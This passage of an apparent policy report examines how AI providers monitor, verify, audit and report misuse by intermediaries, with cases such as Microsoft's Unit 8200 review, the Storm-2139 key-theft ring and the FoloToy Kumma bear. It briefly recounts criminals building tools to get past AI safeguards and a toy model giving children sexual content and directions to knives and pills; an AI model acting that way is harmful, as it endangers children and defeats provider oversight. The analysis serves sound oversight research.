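OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such identifiers for products that individuals use, but does not require them. The integrator makes one by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a code that does not show the original. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests an identifier for the visit, so OpenAI learns much less about a shopper who comes back another day.

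Anthropic is testing a more elaborate version, described in *Create User Profile*, that lets an integrator register an individual who uses its product or a company to which it resells access to Claude. In the retailer's chain, the software firm could indicate whether a profile stands for a person or for another business with its own customers. Every other detail is optional, however, and *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify what the integrator enters. Checking whether the intermediaries themselves are genuine is a separate task.

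Intermediaries can pass user identifiers along. Vercel gives developers a single connection to many companies' models, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that it forwards identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if the developer supplies them. Each identifier goes to the company that serves the request. If a software firm uses Claude on Bedrock, that company is AWS, so the identifier can help AWS find a fraudster but presumably never reaches Anthropic.

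Supplying identifiers is in integrators' own interest, because a provider that can single out one shopper has less need to suspend 40 retailers. OpenAI can block one identifier without suspending the rest of the account. It currently applies these blocks to suspicious requests about biology and chemistry, so a phishing email might not lead to one. It also cannot yet reverse a block on an individual identifier, which is a serious drawback given how many flags are false.

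Requiring identifiers from every large integrator would probably improve detection more than a slightly better classifier would. It would reduce privacy to a limited extent, because the provider could link one person's requests over time, and anyone who already had an email address could hash it and look for a match. An integrator can avoid the second problem by using a random code instead of a hashed email address and not sharing the list that links codes to names.

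### What monitoring has caught

The cases that providers publish come mostly from accounts they supply directly. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts and working out the extent of the operation.

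OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and most of the cases it describes involve ChatGPT accounts. Its February 2026 report includes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against the government's critics. Much of that campaign relied on other tools, and OpenAI learned of it because the user had described it in the text, which gave investigators much more information than a count of flags would have.

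Misuse through intermediaries appears less often. Anthropic's August 2025 report mentions a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude and other models for romance scams. The bot's operator was the integrator and the scammers were its end users. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It said some of the access came from unauthorised resellers. To trace the companies, it used IP addresses, other information about the requests, and tips from others in the industry.

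The customer can also be a victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from businesses. The requests then appear to come from a trusted company, and the clearest sign of misuse may be a sudden change in how its account is used.

None of these reports can count the cases that monitoring missed, and the companies choose which detected cases to publish. Direct accounts may dominate the published cases because criminals prefer them or because providers can see them best. The reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious offenders, but they give little reason to think that misuse behind intermediaries is rare.

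### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer, Israel's defence ministry, after news reports and protests by Microsoft employees raised concerns about how the Israeli military was using the company's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reached a reassuring conclusion but had to revise it after journalists found out more.

Microsoft carried out an internal review with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. On 15 May the company said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used Azure or its AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

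On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israel's electronic surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July. Some sources told the journalists that the recordings had helped the military choose bombing targets.

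Microsoft then ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions, citing its ban on the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

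Smith also said that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers had read the ministry's data, because the company promises customers not to. The second review used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. Similar records would have been available to the first review, so the privacy promise does not fully explain why it found so little. The Guardian reported that some executives suspected staff in Israel of withholding what they knew.

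A provider cannot tell what a storage account contains from its size, but it can use the size to decide which customer to question. In May the reviewers had only a broad concern about the war, but by September they had a named unit, a location and an alleged purpose that they could compare with the company's records. Classifiers for chatbot requests would not have helped much, because most of the material was stored audio that nobody had to submit to a language model.

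### Privacy, and who else could do the screening

Microsoft's promise not to read customers' data matters to businesses that handle other people's confidential information. A law firm may have no right to let someone at a model provider read a client's papers, even to look for criminal activity. The companies Anthropic consulted raised similar concerns about unpublished financial information and drug safety reports. For some of them, adding another company that stores data means notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. InfoQ quotes an anonymous Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms as saying that a large bank there bans Claude on Azure because of how its data is handled.

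The people affected have even less say. A patient whose details appear in a hospital's request, for example, has no contract with the model provider and may not know it exists. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats the business customer as the controller of such data, so the patient would have to take any questions to the hospital.

Stored text can also reach people who should not have it, as the travellers' photographs did at Perceptics, or become evidence in a lawsuit. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

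One option is to have software screen the text without letting a person read it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a suspected risk, and the customer can look up the details in its own records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where an AI service stores private data, for how long, and what it does with it. OpenAI's design handles storage and human access well, but the software still has to examine the text, and a customer can still lose service because of a mistaken flag. Most flags are likely to be false, and OpenAI's staff cannot settle a doubtful one unless the customer agrees to show them the conversation.

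The intermediary could also do the reviewing. Anthropic's new system sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff are already cleared to read the material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must therefore find people to handle them. A bank has good reason to do this if the alert concerns a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

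The incentive is weaker when the suspect is a paying client of the intermediary, and it disappears if the intermediary's own management is behind the misuse. The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov was an extreme case. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems running for these customers, and it can withdraw the temporary zero-retention option in response to misuse. OpenAI's approach is somewhat safer here because the provider at least learns that something serious may have happened.

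Providers can also study summaries of conversations. In 2024 Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system that has a model summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. They used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, whose conversations had looked unremarkable individually. Because this method hides small groups, it is better suited to spotting new kinds of misuse, which the provider can then train classifiers to recognise, than to finding one fraudster among 100,000 shoppers.

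Summaries could also show outsiders how people use AI through intermediaries, but so far they have mainly covered direct use. In a pilot, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The conversations all came from individuals on Anthropic's own consumer plans, and none came from API customers.

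## Checking who the intermediaries are and whether they keep the rules

Abuse monitoring examines what passes through an account, but a fraudster who loses one account can open another under a new name. Know-your-customer checks, which AI companies borrowed from banking, verify who a customer is and sometimes what it does and whom it serves. Audits check whether a genuine customer keeps its promises.

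### What customers have to prove

An email address, a phone number and a payment card have usually been enough to open an ordinary API account, but providers ask for more when the model is more capable. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations that want certain advanced models to verify themselves with a government identity document. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows anyone opening accounts in bulk. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who prove their identity fewer refusals on defensive work. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 it offered the model only to organisations it had selected.

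Cloud platforms also collect information about their customers. AWS has first-time users of Claude on Bedrock fill in a form with their company's name, website and industry, the intended users and the purpose. Ownership can also matter. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Checking a director's passport won't show who owns the company, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may well have a Singaporean director.

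None of these checks independently verifies the retailer in the shopping assistant's chain. OpenAI's document check identifies a person at the software firm. The firm describes its own intended users on the AWS form, and it may sign up a new client a year after completing it. Anthropic's user profiles likewise rely on what the integrator enters.

The software firm already knows who the retailer is because it sends the retailer invoices. So the easiest way to extend the checks would be a flow-down clause that obliges integrators to verify their business customers and keep records the provider can inspect. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department similarly proposed that American cloud companies make their foreign resellers verify customers. Requiring shoppers to prove their identity to ask about a refund would be excessive, and a pseudonymous identifier is enough to block one person who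 misuses the assistant.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were generating illicit content with its customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify an account. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants that December.

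Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, named four members of a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some members built tools for getting around AI safeguards, others adapted the tools and sold access at several prices, and the buyers made forbidden images, often sexual ones of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the group's services had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm.

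The customers whose keys leaked were genuine, so stricter sign-up checks would not have helped. They needed to store their keys more carefully.

False accounts are a better target for identity checks. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. The case involved about 24,000 accounts, which averaged about 700 exchanges each, an unremarkable number for a business. In one of the three campaigns, Anthropic noticed that accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern, which a provider that examined each account separately could have missed.

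In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in the case because it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. Even so, the figures show that banning resale does little if a reseller can open accounts faster than the provider closes them.

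In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers' costs have fallen because they combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not estimate how many attackers used each. Someone who downloads an open model needs no account, so identity checks are most useful for models that are much more capable than any available for download. Martin also reports the agency's view that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so potential victims can do a lot to protect themselves without waiting for providers to improve their checks.

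### Four ways to audit an intermediary

A company whose identity has been verified can still break its promises. The software firm, for example, may ignore complaints about phishing emails. An auditor could check for this in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in what they can detect.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the firm's contracts, policies and training records | A contract that never mentions the provider's usage policy | Rules that staff ignore |
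| Technical testing | Sends the assistant test requests, including forbidden ones | An assistant that writes phishing emails | What the firm does with stored conversations |
| On-site inspection | Examines computers and logs, and interviews staff | Unanswered complaints, or transcripts kept too long | Anything the firm hid or deleted before the visit |
| Continuous measurement | Tracks figures such as flags per user | A sudden change in how one retailer uses the assistant | Breaches that leave the figures unchanged |

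Perceptics would probably have passed a document review, because it had agreed to CBP's rules, but an inspection of its servers would have found the travellers' photographs. Technical testing is more useful for phishing emails, because an assistant's answers show whether it will write them.

### How often an audit has to happen

Suppose a provider has 25 partners and audits four of them a year, about the pace at which CBP assessed its airlines. If it audits them in turn, each partner gets one audit every 6.25 years (25 ÷ 4), so a partner that has just been audited knows it will not be audited again for about six years. Choosing partners at random avoids this, because each has a 16 per cent chance of an audit every year, whatever happened the year before. But about one partner in six would then go ten years without an audit.

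Audits also miss things. If an audit finds an existing breach half the time, a partner that breaks the rules has an 8 per cent chance of being caught in a given year (0.16 × 0.5). Let *G* be what the partner gains each year from the breach, *p* the yearly chance of being caught, and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rules stops paying when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* ÷ *p*.

With *p* at 0.08, the penalty has to exceed 12.5 times the yearly gain. If the software firm earns $20,000 a year from a retailer it ought to drop, the penalty has to exceed $250,000. The ratio stays the same if the firm carries on for several years, because its gains build up until it is caught. A company that cares about its reputation might behave well under a smaller penalty, but a few audits achieve little if the penalty is small.

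The provider can improve its odds of catching violations without doing more audits by focusing on partners that look risky. Suppose it puts five partners in a high-risk group and gives them three of its four audits.

| Selection | Yearly chance of an audit | Yearly chance of being caught | Penalty needed, as a multiple of yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 25 at random | 16% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Three of the five high-risk partners | 60% | 30% | 3.3 |
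| One of the other 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 40 |

How well this works depends on the accuracy of the risk ratings. If five partners are breaking the rules and four of them are in the high-risk group, the provider can expect to catch about 1.2 a year, compared with 0.4 under random selection. If the ratings are no better than chance, only one of the five will typically be in that group, and the provider will catch 0.4 a year, the same as under random selection. But the other 20 partners would still have very little chance of being audited, so it is worth keeping at least one random audit.

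Sampling to find faults has the same weakness. CBP's analysts review two flights a week from each airport. If a fault affects 10 per cent of an airport's flights, there is a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one of the two has it. On average, the fault would continue for about five weeks before the sample included it. For a 95 per cent chance of catching it in the first week, the analysts would need to review 29 flights.

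An automatic check can cover every flight. Suppose an airport has 100 flights a week, ten of them faulty, and the software recognises each faulty flight half the time. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A mediocre check of every flight is therefore more likely to find a fault than a perfect check of two flights, provided the fault affects something the software measures. Match rates would reveal a broken camera but not an airline that was secretly storing photographs.

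Random audits are a much weaker deterrent for a large model provider. If it has 5,000 integrators and audits 50 a year at random, the chance of catching a given offender is 0.5 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed 200 times the yearly gain. The provider would have to rely mostly on automatic alerts to choose which integrators to inspect.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

These calculations all depend on auditors reporting what they find. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors did so in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and no audit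 firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 factories under a different audit system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per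 audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the factories that kept the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to give a false reading of this kind. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

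The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit.

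Because the factories got all the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

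Companies normally choose and pay the auditors who certify their security, so an integrator's certificate deserves some of the same doubt as Gujarat's old audit reports. A model provider could instead collect a fee from integrators, assign the auditors itself and have someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. It would then need to act on bad reports, because honest auditing in Gujarat changed behaviour only where factories expected serious penalties.

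### Why an audit of a rented model expires

The rechecks in Gujarat worked partly because a factory changes little in ten days. A product built on a rented model may change more, because the provider can alter the model while the integrator does nothing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured the difference over a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models act as investors and decide how much money to give startups. Only the founder's name and university varied between pitches, so any difference in funding had to come from those details.

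A year later, Google and Mistral had retired two of the models. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and it had changed too. It still favoured founders from elite universities when given identical prompts, but by 0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.47, and it no longer favoured founders with French names.

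The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is good but not conclusive. A joint test of nine effects found a difference that chance would produce about once in 200 times, but no individual effect passed the study's strictest test. There is also no record of which version produced the 2025 responses, so Facchini cannot tell what changed. The retirements are certain, and they alone would have made three of the four audits useless for describing a product still in service.

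An old audit can also lead auditors to check the wrong measure. DeepSeek's earlier model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, which an auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed.

Some findings lasted. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in every model and at every date when they used the original pitch. An audit may therefore reveal a tendency that many models share, even when its estimate of the tendency's size is no longer right for the product in use.

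Integrators get little warning of changes. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a standard model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice when their policies said six, though OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. On 8 October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it announced in a changelog but not in the model's responses. By contrast, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

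Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or redirection, or when the recorded version changes, and wants every response to identify the model that produced it. Repeating the technical tests is practical because software can rerun them overnight. The integrator should also repeat them when it rewrites its own system prompt. A new model doesn't change the firm's contracts or its handling of old transcripts, so those parts of the audit remain valid.

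### Evaluators inside the model companies

Outsiders now scrutinise model providers much more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

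These evaluators have far better access than most auditors, but the companies chose them, as in the old system in Gujarat. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's AI research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR has still published sharp criticism of Anthropic, so being chosen has not made it deferential so far.

Integrators face no comparable scrutiny. A provider can ask them questions, and a large client may require a security certificate, but no evaluator works inside the software firm and reads complaints about its assistant. Placing evaluators in thousands of small companies would be impractical. The evaluators already inside the model providers could partly fill the gap by reporting how many intermediaries each provider has verified, audited and suspended. GAO exposed CBP's missing audits by asking much the same question.

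### Banks that answer for their partners

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out the law that supports their work. Examiners are public officials with legal powers, and they supervise both banks' own conduct and how banks manage the companies they work with. In joint guidance from June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators told banks that using another company does not reduce their responsibility. A bank should investigate a partner before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the relationship to end. An equivalent rule for AI would make one company, perhaps the model provider or the deployer, responsible for every intermediary it used.

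The collapse of Synapse in 2024 tested this approach. Synapse connected financial apps to the banks that held the app users' money, and it kept the ledger of how much belonged to each user. It filed for bankruptcy in April, and the next month one of the banks, Evolve Bank & Trust, lost access to Synapse's system and froze payments. More than 100,000 people could not access about $265 million. In June the court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported that the banks held only about $180 million of it, a shortfall of $85 million. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the loss because no bank had failed.

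The banks had a clear duty to supervise Synapse, but they depended on Synapse's records to know whose money they held. Regulators were also slow to act. Federal Reserve examiners found in 2023 that Evolve managed its financial technology partnerships poorly, but the Federal Reserve did not issue its enforcement order until June 2024, after Synapse's bankruptcy. It said the order was unrelated to the bankruptcy. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed requiring banks that hold such accounts to have direct access to records of each owner's balance and to reconcile them daily.

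The rules gave customers more companies to pursue after the collapse, and one collapse does not prove the rules useless. But making a company responsible for its partners works badly if only the partners have the records. A model provider has the same problem as the banks when only the software firm knows which retailer sent a request. Having the provider store user identifiers would solve the problem more reliably than a contractual promise to cooperate.

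### The cost to small developers

An identity check takes most developers a few minutes, though it can shut out people without an accepted document. Audits are a heavier burden, especially for small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A $20,000 audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a firm with sales of $10 million, but 20 per cent for a firm with sales of $100,000. In Gujarat the extra cost was only about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300. But the cost of measuring wastewater in India is a poor guide to the price of inspecting a software company, and the estimate of benefits depends on strong assumptions.

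Illicit resellers already divide their traffic among thousands of accounts, so a per-account threshold that exempted small customers would be simple but would also exempt every one of those accounts. Anthropic said that startup programmes, which exist to make access easier for small companies, were also among the routes fraudsters exploited most.

How closely a firm is checked should depend more on what it does with the model than on its size. A two-person company whose assistant answers questions about refunds probably needs only an identity check and an automatic test after each model update, but one that sells general access to thousands of anonymous customers should be audited, however small its revenue. Paying for audits from a central pool, with larger integrators contributing more, would keep the cost manageable and stop firms from choosing their own auditors.

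Small developers also have reason to be wary of inspections by model providers. Providers sell products of their own, and by inspecting an integrator they could learn how a competitor's product works and who buys it. An outside auditor could limit this risk by telling the provider only whether the integrator complied and what breaches occurred.

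## Reporting misuse and acting on it

Audits are too infrequent to catch most misuse as it happens. A company is more likely to learn of it from a complaint or from its own software flagging a request, and the information then has to reach a party that can stop it. In November 2025 a consumer group tested a talking teddy bear, and OpenAI suspended the bear's maker.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells a $99 stuffed bear called Kumma that talks to children through a rented language model. FoloToy is both the integrator and the deployer, and the child is both the end user and the person affected. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model through a website.

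Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and changed the subject. Its safeguards failed in longer conversations, some up to an hour long. After a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. It also brought up explicit role-play scenarios unprompted.

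The other two toys, Curio's Grok and the Miko 3 robot, deflected most of these questions. Curio's fine print lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If Grok also runs on an OpenAI model, much of the difference between Grok and FoloToy's toy probably comes from safeguards that Curio added and FoloToy did not.

The testers were adults who kept returning to the subject, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys also gave different answers at different times. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often children heard it.

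Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from another model, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Later accounts confused the two models. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributed the match instructions to GPT-4o. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributed the directions to knives and pills to Mistral. A complaint based on either account could have gone to a company unable to fix the problem. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, for instance, had no effect on Mistral's model.

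PIRG seems to have noticed the problem before OpenAI did. Before the researchers published, OpenAI told them that it monitors its services for violations, but in its quoted statements about the suspension it does not mention flagging the problem earlier. A classifier could easily miss conversations like these, because adults may discuss their sexual preferences with a chatbot. FoloToy's system prompt may have described a children's toy, in which case OpenAI received that context with every request.

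PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day it announced that OpenAI had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that the company then stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

Sales resumed later that month, after what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models owners could select, and inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. But AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

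Kumma most likely returned using Coze, since FoloToy's website and OpenAI's denial are consistent with each other. The GPT-5.1 listing remains unexplained. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's downloadable models. FoloToy could also have rented GPT-5.1 through another company, and OpenAI might not have been able to see that arrangement. Parents have no practical way to find out which of these explanations is true.

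### What changed for children's products

In the same follow-up, PIRG tested how easily a new developer could build a similar toy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three platforms as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop the testers.

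Google bars developers from using its models in products aimed at people under 18. Anthropic allows such products if the developer adds suitable safeguards and tells users they are talking to an AI. But NBC News found that Anthropic's extra rules for these products never appeared to developers who signed up as individuals. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models and makes them responsible for keeping minors safe, even though it doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT.

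PIRG found more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, despite Google's ban. Some sellers misspelt the names of OpenAI's products, so their claims may be false. OpenAI responded by citing its existing policies, its classifiers and its record of acting against developers, but did not announce any new check on toymakers.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, said that in an AI company's position she would at least want a list of everyone making products for children. Asking developers whether they make such products would help, even though a dishonest one could lie. The provider could apply stricter filters to the products that developers declared, and a false answer would be a simple reason to close an account.

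### How a complaint reaches the model provider

PIRG could contact OpenAI directly and attract press coverage, but an ordinary complaint has to go through more organizations. Suppose the fraudster sends a bank customer a phishing email written by the retailer's shopping assistant. The customer may report the email to the bank or the police, but has no reason to suspect that a shop's chatbot wrote it. The complaint can be passed up the chain only if somebody finds the conversation that produced the email.

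| Step | What obliges them to report | Where the report can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Victim to bank or police | Usually nothing | Nobody connects the email with the assistant |
| Retailer to software firm | Their contract, if it covers misuse | The retailer closes the shopper's account and tells nobody |
| Software firm to cloud platform or model provider | The provider's terms, which may only require answers to its questions | The firm fears that the provider will suspend its account |
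| Cloud platform to model provider | Any agreement between the two companies | The platform deals with the customer itself and passes nothing on |
| Model provider to a public authority | Incident-reporting laws, for the gravest harms | The harm is too small for the law to cover |

The software firm is in the most awkward position, because reporting one retailer could lose it service for the other 39. Perceptics and Unisys had a one-hour reporting deadline, but CBP learned of their breach from the news. Integrators would report more to a provider that promised to restrict only the offending user, provided the integrator reported promptly and could identify that user.

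Evidence can also be lost when reports are slow. Suppose the retailer takes two weeks to pass on a complaint, the software firm takes another two and the cloud platform takes one. The report reaches the provider after 35 days, but many providers normally delete unflagged text after 30. The provider would have to rely on whatever transcripts the retailer or the software firm had kept. The software firm could avoid this by sending the provider the time of the conversation and the user's identifier on the day it received the complaint, and asking it to preserve the text during the investigation.

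### How a flag reaches the user

If the provider detects the phishing request first, it may have a pseudonymous identifier but not the fraudster's name. It has to ask the firm which retailer the identifier belongs to, and the retailer then has to match it to a shopper. This fails if the firm never sent identifiers, if it did not keep the list linking them to users, or if the shopper had not logged in.

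No general law sets a deadline for any of these messages. Anthropic's terms promise a suspended customer notice, but even that notice need not contain enough detail to find one shopper. Telling the intermediary too much is also risky. If the retailer's own manager is sending the emails, a warning gives the manager time to delete the records, so the provider may need to preserve its evidence and contact the police first.

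### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. For a high-risk system, the duty to report falls mainly on the company that puts it on the market under its own name, which is usually the integrator.

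| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model provider, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the integrator, to a national authority | Normally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
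| California's SB 53 | Model provider, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large model providers, to the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, misuse in an integrator's product can be reportable if it leads to a serious incident. A serious incident is a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code also asks model providers to make it easier for integrators and users to report incidents to them. The rules for high-risk systems will cover the integrator's product directly and will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the integrator immediately. However,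 a shopping assistant that answers questions about refunds is not normally high-risk.

SB 53 also does not exempt incidents in an integrator's product, but its threshold is much higher. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases where a provider loses control of a model, a model deceives its developer, or someone steals or tampers with a model and people are hurt as a result. The RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar definitions, so both laws would cover misuse behind an intermediary only in extreme cases.

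None of these laws would have required OpenAI or FoloToy to report Kumma's conversations with PIRG's researchers, because nobody suffered serious harm. They also would not normally cover a phishing email that costs one person a few hundred dollars.

The threshold is high for a good reason: if every forbidden request produced a report, regulators would have no time to investigate the serious ones. But the deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a provider that cannot see how its intermediaries' customers use its model may have nothing to report. California partly addresses this by requiring its emergency office to accept reports from the public as well, so an integrator's employee could report a catastrophe without waiting for the model provider to notice it.

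Another US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to a national clearing house, however few people it affects. OpenAI says it made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025.

### Sanctions and why providers may not use them

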